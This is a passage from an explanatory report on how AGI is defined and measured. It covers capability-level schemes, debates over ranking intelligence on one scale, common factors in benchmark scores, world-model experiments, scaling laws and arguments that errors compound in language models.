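| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that needs no supervision (not yet possible, in their view) |

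Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose to use less of it. For example, a driving examiner would want the candidate to drive even if the car could drive itself. By contrast, OpenAI's charter requires a system to be "highly autonomous" to count as AGI.

Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to work well only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, partly because a fully autonomous system must recognize when to consult a person. Companies began selling agents long before anyone claimed to have built Exceptional AGI. Most of these agents work under some supervision, so they don't refute the prediction, but they show that developers will give AI more freedom to act before it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

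### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's levels became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company had shown them to its staff. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that briefly described each level, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*.

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems as well as humans |
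| 3 | Agents | Take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with inventions |
| 5 | Organizations | Do all the work of an organisation |

*OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the general outline. Other details come only from reports of what executives told employees. The executives reportedly said that OpenAI was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2, and described a Reasoner as a system that does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. This description is more specific than the document's wording, but neither includes a test.

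The list does not mention AGI. Goldman asks whether OpenAI would claim to have reached AGI at level 4, at level 5 or at a later one. The omission mattered commercially because the contract with Microsoft still had its AGI clause.

In OpenAI's scheme, unlike DeepMind's, an AI can reach a higher level without meeting the lower ones. For example, an AI could help with an invention by suggesting a useful chemical to a researcher, without taking any actions itself. The order of OpenAI's levels is therefore a prediction about how AI will develop, which can be checked against what happens.

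### Whether OpenAI's levels came in order

If level 3 only requires an AI to take some actions, the order has held up fairly well for language models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months after the levels became public. Agents that could edit files and run programs followed, and reports of major mathematical results by AI came mostly in 2026.

If level 3 requires agents to be reliable, models reached level 4 first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent mathematical achievements by AI, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, hundreds of manuscripts that a system generated in one batch, and faster matrix multiplication methods from 2025. Some other items on the list are only proposed results, but proof-checking software has verified many of the manuscripts' proofs.

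Agents still failed often at this time, as Astra did on AutomationBench. In the MirrorCode benchmark, an AI works alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The best score by July 2026 was 56%, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Models were therefore producing new mathematics before agents were reliable.

One likely reason is that mathematicians and software can check a proof, so a system can fail many times without doing any harm. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have about a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof. An agent that handles a company's invoices lacks this advantage because each mistake may have consequences. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and a job has 100 steps, it completes the job without error only about 37% of the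 time. Inventing something is usually harder for people than routine office work, but machines will not necessarily learn to do it later.

The order looks even worse if narrow systems count, because AlphaFold would then be an Innovator that came before ChatGPT, the best-known Chatbot. Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of AI advancing scientific discovery, and AlphaFold was doing this in 2021.

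Some of the levels may still depend on each other. Level 5 probably requires a strong version of level 3, because it is hard to see how an AI could do the work of a whole organisation without taking actions reliably. But the evidence suggests that not every route to AGI has to pass through all five levels in order.

### Putting all intelligence on one scale

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), a later scheme, tries to replace short descriptions with numbers. It rates systems on ten qualities, including autonomy, memory, physical ability and economic output, and combines the ratings into one index using a weighted geometric average. The scale runs from fixed office automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4, with superintelligence beyond it. Someone still has to choose the ten qualities and their weights, and the paper illustrates the index with synthetic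 experiments instead of measurements of real systems.

Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Hutter, put AGI and superintelligence on a continuum based loosely on Legg and Hutter's formula. In their usage, AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to Competent AGI.

Their standard for superintelligence is far higher than level 5 of the 2023 scheme, which requires a system to outperform every individual person. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle build a superintelligence themselves and have it solve the problem. A theoretical system with the highest possible score ranks above superintelligence,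 but no computer can fully run it.

Genewein and colleagues consider four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new methods, large groups of AI systems that work together, and AI that improves AI. They expect systems to improve unevenly across tasks. They think the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are, and that a system may remain much better at some tasks than others even if its average performance rises smoothly.

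A jagged profile can therefore fit on a single scale if people can agree how to calculate the average. Genewein and colleagues do not apply the formula literally, and suggest that researchers could restrict it to tasks that interest humans. Someone would then have to decide how much each task counts.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, the idea that all intelligent systems belong on one scale. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the speed of progress. People who predict exponential growth in intelligence also rely on this model, because they need a single quantity that grows.

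In their view, the human level is a poor marker for such a scale. People have moved it before. Once machines mastered chess, people stopped treating that mastery as a sign of general intelligence. The marker also favours abilities that humans happen to have. People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories, struggle with abstract logic and would all fail a test of echolocation devised by dolphins.

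Their main argument is that no set of weights is uniquely correct. Suppose two systems and an ordinary person take tests of programming and office work:

| | Programming | Office work | Equal weights | 40% programming, 60% office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| System B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 63 |
| Person | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

With equal weights, A ranks above B, and both are above the human level. Moving ten percentage points of weight from programming to office work puts B first and A below the human level. Both sets of weights are reasonable. A and B would tie if programming had about 45% of the weight.

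However, a third system that scored 95 and 70 would beat A, B and the person whatever the weights. A company's new model often improves on the old one in roughly this way, so a single scale can work well for successive models even if it works badly for systems with different strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their objection applies mainly to a precise human-level mark and to comparisons between very different kinds of mind.

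Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, and they see no sharp line between narrow and general systems. They recommend abandoning the progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence, and describe AI as a "strange intelligence" with a mix of abilities unlike a human's.

A single bizarre mistake is therefore weak evidence about a system's general intelligence. Image classifiers can fail on pictures altered in ways no person would notice, which critics have taken as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel respond by citing experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which the classifiers responded consistently to features that people cannot see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has broad ability. This is a good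 reply to arguments from one example, but an employer would still need to know how often the strange mistakes occur, because even a very intelligent system can be too unreliable for a job.

### Whether AGI must come before superintelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on *The Global Brain Argument*, a forthcoming paper by the philosopher Susan Schneider. Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman in at least one respect but falls below ordinary human ability in others. She puts current chatbots in this category. They are more general than a chess program and exceed people in some ways, but they fail at things most adults find easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of a "savant" as applied to humans, partly because of the stereotypes attached to it.

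Schneider also distinguishes general intelligence in a loose sense from "strict AGI", which behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A chatbot would have to become worse at some things to meet the strict standard, because it knows far more than a normal person and writes far faster. She therefore argues that strict AGI does not have to come before superintelligence. People who wait for a human-like machine as a warning might not notice how capable AI has become.

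Her conclusion holds even if intelligence can be measured on a single scale. A system that rises from below the human level to above it must at some point equal humans overall, but it could do so with a very different mix of abilities. Similarly, a climber must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit but can take a different route from other climbers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and doubt that the scale has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

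The conclusion does not hold for every definition of AGI. Competent AGI is a minimum standard, so a system that greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything would meet it. Superintelligence therefore cannot come before AGI in this sense, but the two could arrive together. For example, a model might be superhuman at nearly everything except learning from experience, which it does so poorly that testers will not call it AGI. If the next version learned better than any human, AI would go from "not AGI" to superintelligence in one release, without a period in which people could study a human-level system.

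Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that superintelligence in virtually every domain is much less likely than very capable AI with some remaining weaknesses. They reason that people will keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from humans. This is less convincing than their argument about weights, because a different architecture makes a different pattern of abilities likely but does not guarantee that humans will stay ahead anywhere. On ARC-AGI-3, people's advantage over the best models shrank greatly within six months.

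### Whether AI test scores share a common factor

The strongest evidence for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that one general ability explained it.

To measure the pattern, researchers look for a common factor, a weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the share of the variation it captures is:

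(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

Five unrelated tests give 20%, and five perfectly correlated tests give 100%. A correlation of 0.71 between every pair gives about 77%.

Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a strong common factor in the scores of 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) each found one in a smaller set of models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker common factor.

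| Study | Data | Variation that the largest factor captures |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores on benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% |
| Studies of people | Many sets of mental tests | 40–60% |

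The percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different tests and statistical methods. Similar tests produce a stronger factor, which Ilić and Gignac suggest may have raised their own figure. They also point out that human scores are less consistent because people get tired or lose concentration. The number of factors can vary too. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues found in an earlier study: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

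Differences in release date make the factor look stronger. Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Benchmark scores are correlated partly for the same reason, since a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Epoch AI found a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that wide gaps between release dates can raise such correlations. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79).

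Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. The common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive. Models' general improvement over time therefore explains only part of the pattern.

### Whether the common factor is weakening

Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened since early 2024, as companies moved from simply enlarging their models to adding specialised training and tools. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. In the next period, it accounted for 64% of the variation on four benchmarks.

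This is weak evidence of a decline. The 92% and 77% figures come from only seven models each, and the 64% figure comes from four, which is too few for Krakauer's test for a second factor. The test did not confirm a second factor in the larger groups. Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to real differences between models, because models released close together should show little improvement over time. But by his dates, the earlier period lasted about a year and the later one only six months, so the earlier models had more time to improve together, which would strengthen their common factor. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and differences between models become less informative as scores approach the maximum.

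Krakauer also subtracted the common factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the calculation itself produces much of this result. The factor in his data is close to a simple average of the five scores, so the remainders show roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. These differences must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. With five equally variable tests, the average correlation between remainders would be −0.25 even without a trade-off, and Krakauer found −0.24.

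The correlations that stayed positive may be more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with doctoral-level science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks. This suggests that smaller groups of abilities exist beneath the common factor.

### What a common factor would show

A strong common factor means that a model's scores on some tests help predict its scores on others. It also makes a single index useful for comparing models, and Epoch AI builds one from 39 benchmarks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Most of the correlations measured across current models are not weak, so ranking those models on a single scale loses less information than their argument might suggest.

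A common factor does not show what causes the correlations. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but in the contingent case progress on a new kind of task would require new investment, and progress would slow if the money ran out.

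Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent case in a second, much smaller factor of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively weak at visual tasks and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the gains apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics. Epoch AI considers this only slight evidence, since specialised training might still improve other abilities.

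A common factor among models also does not put humans on the same scale. It describes how models differ from one another, so a weakness they all share has no effect on it. If every model scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the common factor could capture 100% of the variation in the other scores without reflecting that weakness. Models also do well on some tests that most people fail, and have done badly on some that most people pass. A single index can therefore rank models consistently and still be misleading about whether the best of them has reached the human level.

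Epoch AI suggests distinguishing between the deep and contingent explanations by testing models on unusual tasks that their developers have not trained them for, and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

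## The case that generative models lead to AGI

The stepping-stone argument is the argument that continuing to develop generative models will lead to AGI. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Predicting text well requires modelling what the text is about.
2. The ability that results is general.
3. More computing power, data and training improve that ability predictably.
4. Developers can add whatever is still missing to the same systems.
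5. So continuing to develop these systems leads to AGI.

The first three premises concern what training has already produced and how it improves. The fourth depends on which gaps remain, such as the lack of lasting memory. The conclusion also depends on the definition of AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks the first large language models qualified, which would mean that generative models led to AGI years ago.

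### Whether prediction produces a world model

A program could predict text by storing a long list of correlations between words, or by representing what the text describes and working out the next word from that. Researchers call such a representation a world model. Nobody has a complete description of the world behind ordinary text, so researchers test for world models using small artificial worlds whose rules they know.

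In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and gave the model only lists of squares, with no rules and no picture of the board. The model's top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. Li and colleagues then trained a new copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising games cannot explain the result.

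Li and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from its input. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. Probes of an untrained copy of Othello-GPT were wrong at least 25% of the time, so the model had acquired most of this information in training.

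A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then let the model continue. If the model was using its internal board, its predictions should fit the changed one. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which the model could not have seen in training.

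Later studies strengthened this result. Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe, because a simple one that only took weighted sums of the activations was wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a simple probe could recover the board if it classified pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. A model trained only to predict moves can therefore develop an internal representation of the board without being given one.

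### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's laws explained those shapes and applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a language model would make the same step from prediction to explanation. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

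Vafa and colleagues then gave the model some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it briefly to predict the force elsewhere. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but the predictions were poor. Software that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them made physical sense. In one, the force did not depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison program that had the true positions, speeds and masses.

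They also ran a small test on three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which must have encountered Newton's law in their training text. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. This is weak evidence about language models in general, since the test covered only five solar systems and all three models are now old. The test also shows only that the models failed to recognise a familiar law, and they might have applied it correctly if the prompt had named it.

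*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the original failure to the way Vafa and colleagues represented space. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions had no more in common than distant ones. The model never learned an accurate map of space, which it would have needed to calculate distances and forces.

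Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions a model could see. A model that saw 100 positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the forces less precisely, while a model that saw only two did the reverse. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because a planet's next position depends only on its current position and the one before. The models that saw more positions made better long-range predictions, even though they represented the forces less precisely.

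Training therefore favours whatever improves prediction, which may not be the underlying law. An ellipse is a true and useful description of an orbit, but it would be little help in predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round. The first premise is too strong if it means that good prediction requires a model of the laws that govern the world. There is better support for the weaker claim that training a model to predict often leads it to represent the features of the world that help it predict.

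Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. Their networks often got some squares wrong but still recovered enough of the board to work out the legal moves. Even this partial model of the board was useful for other tasks. When trained to judge which colour had more discs, a network that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the same kind of network without that earlier training.

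### Whether the resulting ability is general

The second premise requires that the abilities a model gains from predicting text carry over to a very wide range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that this had already happened. They compared the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose. The models could handle any topic that people had written about online, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and images as well as text.

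Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found in-context learning especially meaningful. This is a model's ability to do a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, a user could invent the term "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. Nobody would have to build a dataset of equiantonyms first, whereas engineers had to prepare each task for earlier systems.

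In-context learning is good evidence of breadth, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also claimed that the models performed competently at almost any information task that people can do, provided that it can be put into words and the results measured. Arithmetic is such a task, and they acknowledged that the models made simple mistakes in it. In the same year, Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots below Competent at most cognitive tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argued that fixing every flaw would amount to building a superintelligence. This may be true of all the flaws together, but some, such as the inability to remember yesterday's work, are flaws that ordinary people do not have.

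A few months earlier, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers, had made the more cautious claim that an early version of GPT-4 was an early but incomplete form of AGI. As Krakauer recounts, their evidence was that the model could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. Much of this evidence consisted of individual examples, which show what a model can do at its best but not how reliably. The paper is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 scored 27% on the later test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

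In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig by recalling that in the 1960s the AI researcher Marvin Minsky apparently thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. Minsky's mistake is a reason to distrust confident announcements, but it is not evidence about what the models of 2023 could do. Marcus's more specific objection, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already discussed, is that a robust system must include machinery for manipulating symbols according to rules, as older AI programs did.

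Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two forms of this objection. If critics mean that AGI must by definition contain such machinery, no test result could change their minds, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject the requirement. If critics mean that systems without it will not work, a good test can settle the matter. This is a fair reply, but their other point, that a neural network can in theory learn to approximate anything a computer can calculate, is weaker because training may not find the right calculation. The models that Liu and colleagues trained represented forces almost perfectly only when the researchers limited the models' input.

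Agüera y Arcas still defends the second premise. He suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. The term resembles "NP-complete" in computer science, which describes problems that, if solved efficiently, would make a huge class of others efficiently solvable too. Musser points out that language does not work this way in people, since some who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

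The evidence from brain damage shows that people can reason without language, which does not refute his claim that a machine that has mastered language will be able to reason. A better objection is that some abilities have not come with language. GPT-4 wrote fluently but scored zero for visual processing, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Musser notes that current models can use other programs to make up for their weaknesses, which makes language a route to more abilities. But then the whole system is general, rather than the model alone, and part of the system's ability comes from other engineering.

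Others now share Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view that AGI has arrived. According to Johnson, four academics at the University of California San Diego have made the same claim in a Comment in *Nature*. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does things he could do himself, though faster. But a system that could do what Goertzel does would satisfy many definitions of AGI, so his remark is a weaker objection than it sounds.

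### The scaling law behind the third premise

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's training error from its size, data and computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper from DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

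loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The loss is the model's average error per token, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is its number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from training on a limited number of tokens.

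For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If both quantities are ten times as large, it gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the second model needs about 100 times as much to remove about half of the avoidable error.

The difference is small for a single token. Since the loss is −log *p*, a loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%. But the advantage multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model would typically give the correct text a probability hundreds of thousands of times as high.

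Gopher, another DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to predict that a model about a quarter of its size would do better with the same computing power if it trained on much more text. They then built that model, Chinchilla, which has the 70 billion parameters in the example and was trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tests. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence than a formula's fit to past data.

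Scaling laws can also mislead developers. An earlier law, from 2020, implied that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text, so developers built very large models and trained them on too little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly constant because the exponents for size and data are nearly equal.

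The Chinchilla formula needed correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The formula fitted them badly, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants and partly because their fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The corrected constants give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model with ten times as many parameters and training tokens.

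The corrections did not change the main recommendation, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached it by two other methods. However, the unavoidable error in the corrected formula is 1.82 instead of 1.69, so Chinchilla was closer to the limit than originally estimated and had less to gain from further training of the same kind.

### Why a lower loss does not show which abilities appear

The scaling law predicts a model's average loss over every token in a huge body of text, and a valuable new ability may barely change that average. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard mathematics problem, and the probability a model typically gives these answers rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. The model could lower its average loss much more by getting slightly better at predicting common words.

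Different abilities also improve at different speeds. Krakauer fitted straight lines to benchmark scores over time and found that scores rose by about 34 percentage points a year in competition mathematics, but only about 9 on a broad test of knowledge. Part of the difference is due to models already being closer to the maximum score on the knowledge test.

Some abilities, which researchers called "emergent", have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. For example, small models failed almost every five-digit arithmetic problem, while models above a certain size solved most of them. If important abilities appear without warning, the third premise is doubtful, because a smooth fall in loss would not help anyone predict them.

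Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite a reply by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who argue that the method of scoring can create the jump. Suppose a model has to get five digits right and has the same chance of success on each one:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model whose accuracy on each digit improves from 50% to 90% appears to go from almost useless to fairly good if testers give credit only for a completely correct answer, but the improvement looks gradual if they give credit for each digit. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that general intelligence is continuous and that new abilities do not mysteriously appear at some critical size.

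The reply is convincing for tests like this one, but its conclusion goes too far, because scoring can produce some jumps without producing all of them. The jump can also matter in practice, since a company cannot use invoices with four correct digits out of five. Partial credit could help forecasters see a useful ability coming, but only if they already know which ability to measure and how its parts combine.

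### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A better test of the third premise would follow what models can do rather than their loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. It then chooses the values that best fit all the known scores with this formula:

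expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 10 points below should score about 27%. Because benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they have never taken the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

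| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The leading score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and by about 25 points in the next 21 months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024 and reached about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress has therefore stayed fast but has not clearly accelerated again.

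This is good evidence that models have kept improving at a steady rate across many tests, but weaker evidence for the third premise, which is about the effect of computing power, data and training. The index measures capability over time, and steady improvement could continue just because companies spend far more each year or discover new methods. Results can also differ between indexes. For example, Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same score as the model before it.

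### The shift to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the initial training to predict text, with larger models and more data. They have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, and they also let models generate long passages of reasoning before answering.

Krakauer found that his common factor in benchmark scores began to rise faster around mid-2024, which he connects with the new reasoning models. The timing fits only roughly, because Epoch dates the change to April, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

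Without any further training, longer reasoning more than tripled Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The Chinchilla formula cannot predict this difference because it has no term for the length of a model's reasoning. It also has no term for reinforcement learning. Developers need new scaling laws to forecast the results of these methods, and the old law's good fit is not evidence that the new ones will hold.

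People who accept the stepping-stone argument can reasonably see the shift as support for it. The new systems are still generative models, and more computing power still improves them. Pretraining also makes reinforcement learning possible, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes. If a pretrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If an untrained model would solve it once in a billion attempts, its chance of a success in 1,000 attempts is about one in a million.

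But the shift to reinforcement learning means the argument needs a further premise, that training on tasks with checkable answers also improves performance on tasks without them. According to the first two premises, ability should be broad because text covers almost everything, so a model that predicts it well has to learn about almost everything. Reinforcement learning improves performance on the tasks that developers choose and can score, such as programming and mathematics, and the improvement may or may not carry over to other tasks.

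The evidence for this extra premise is mixed. Opus 5's smaller gain on Witness and the Claude models' relative weakness in mathematics suggest that improvements carry over only partly, even to other tasks with checkable answers. Mollick's trials of Fable suggest that skill at programming does not guarantee good judgement about the finished work. A rising index built from scorable tests cannot show whether the premise is true, because poor judgement of this kind hardly affects the index.

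## Whether the remaining gaps can be closed by extending the same models

The fourth premise of the stepping-stone argument is that developers can close the remaining gaps in generative models by extending those models. Critics point out that the models make mistakes that can accumulate over a long task, stop learning when training ends, need far more text than a person does, and handle the physical world poorly. A larger model might close some of these gaps and an added component might close others, but some may require a different kind of system.

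### Whether mistakes must accumulate

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard while working at Meta and New York University, called language models "doomed" because they produce text one token at a time. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

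If a language model has an independent 1% chance of error at each token, the chance that its output contains no errors is about 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun concluded that this problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no way to recover from them. He suggests an alternative in which a system moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of getting back at each step. If the chance of going off track is 1% per step, the results are:

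| Chance of getting back on track, per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

Even a small chance of recovering from an error prevents the collapse that LeCun predicted. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems better but reports no results. Which formula fits better probably depends on whether a system can check and undo its steps, as it can in a proof but not after emailing the wrong contract to a client.

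*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a given level. If the model gets each step right with probability *p* and never recovers from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a success rate of 50%, an accuracy of 99% per step allows 69 steps, 99.9% allows 693, and 99.99% allows 6,931. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps, can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

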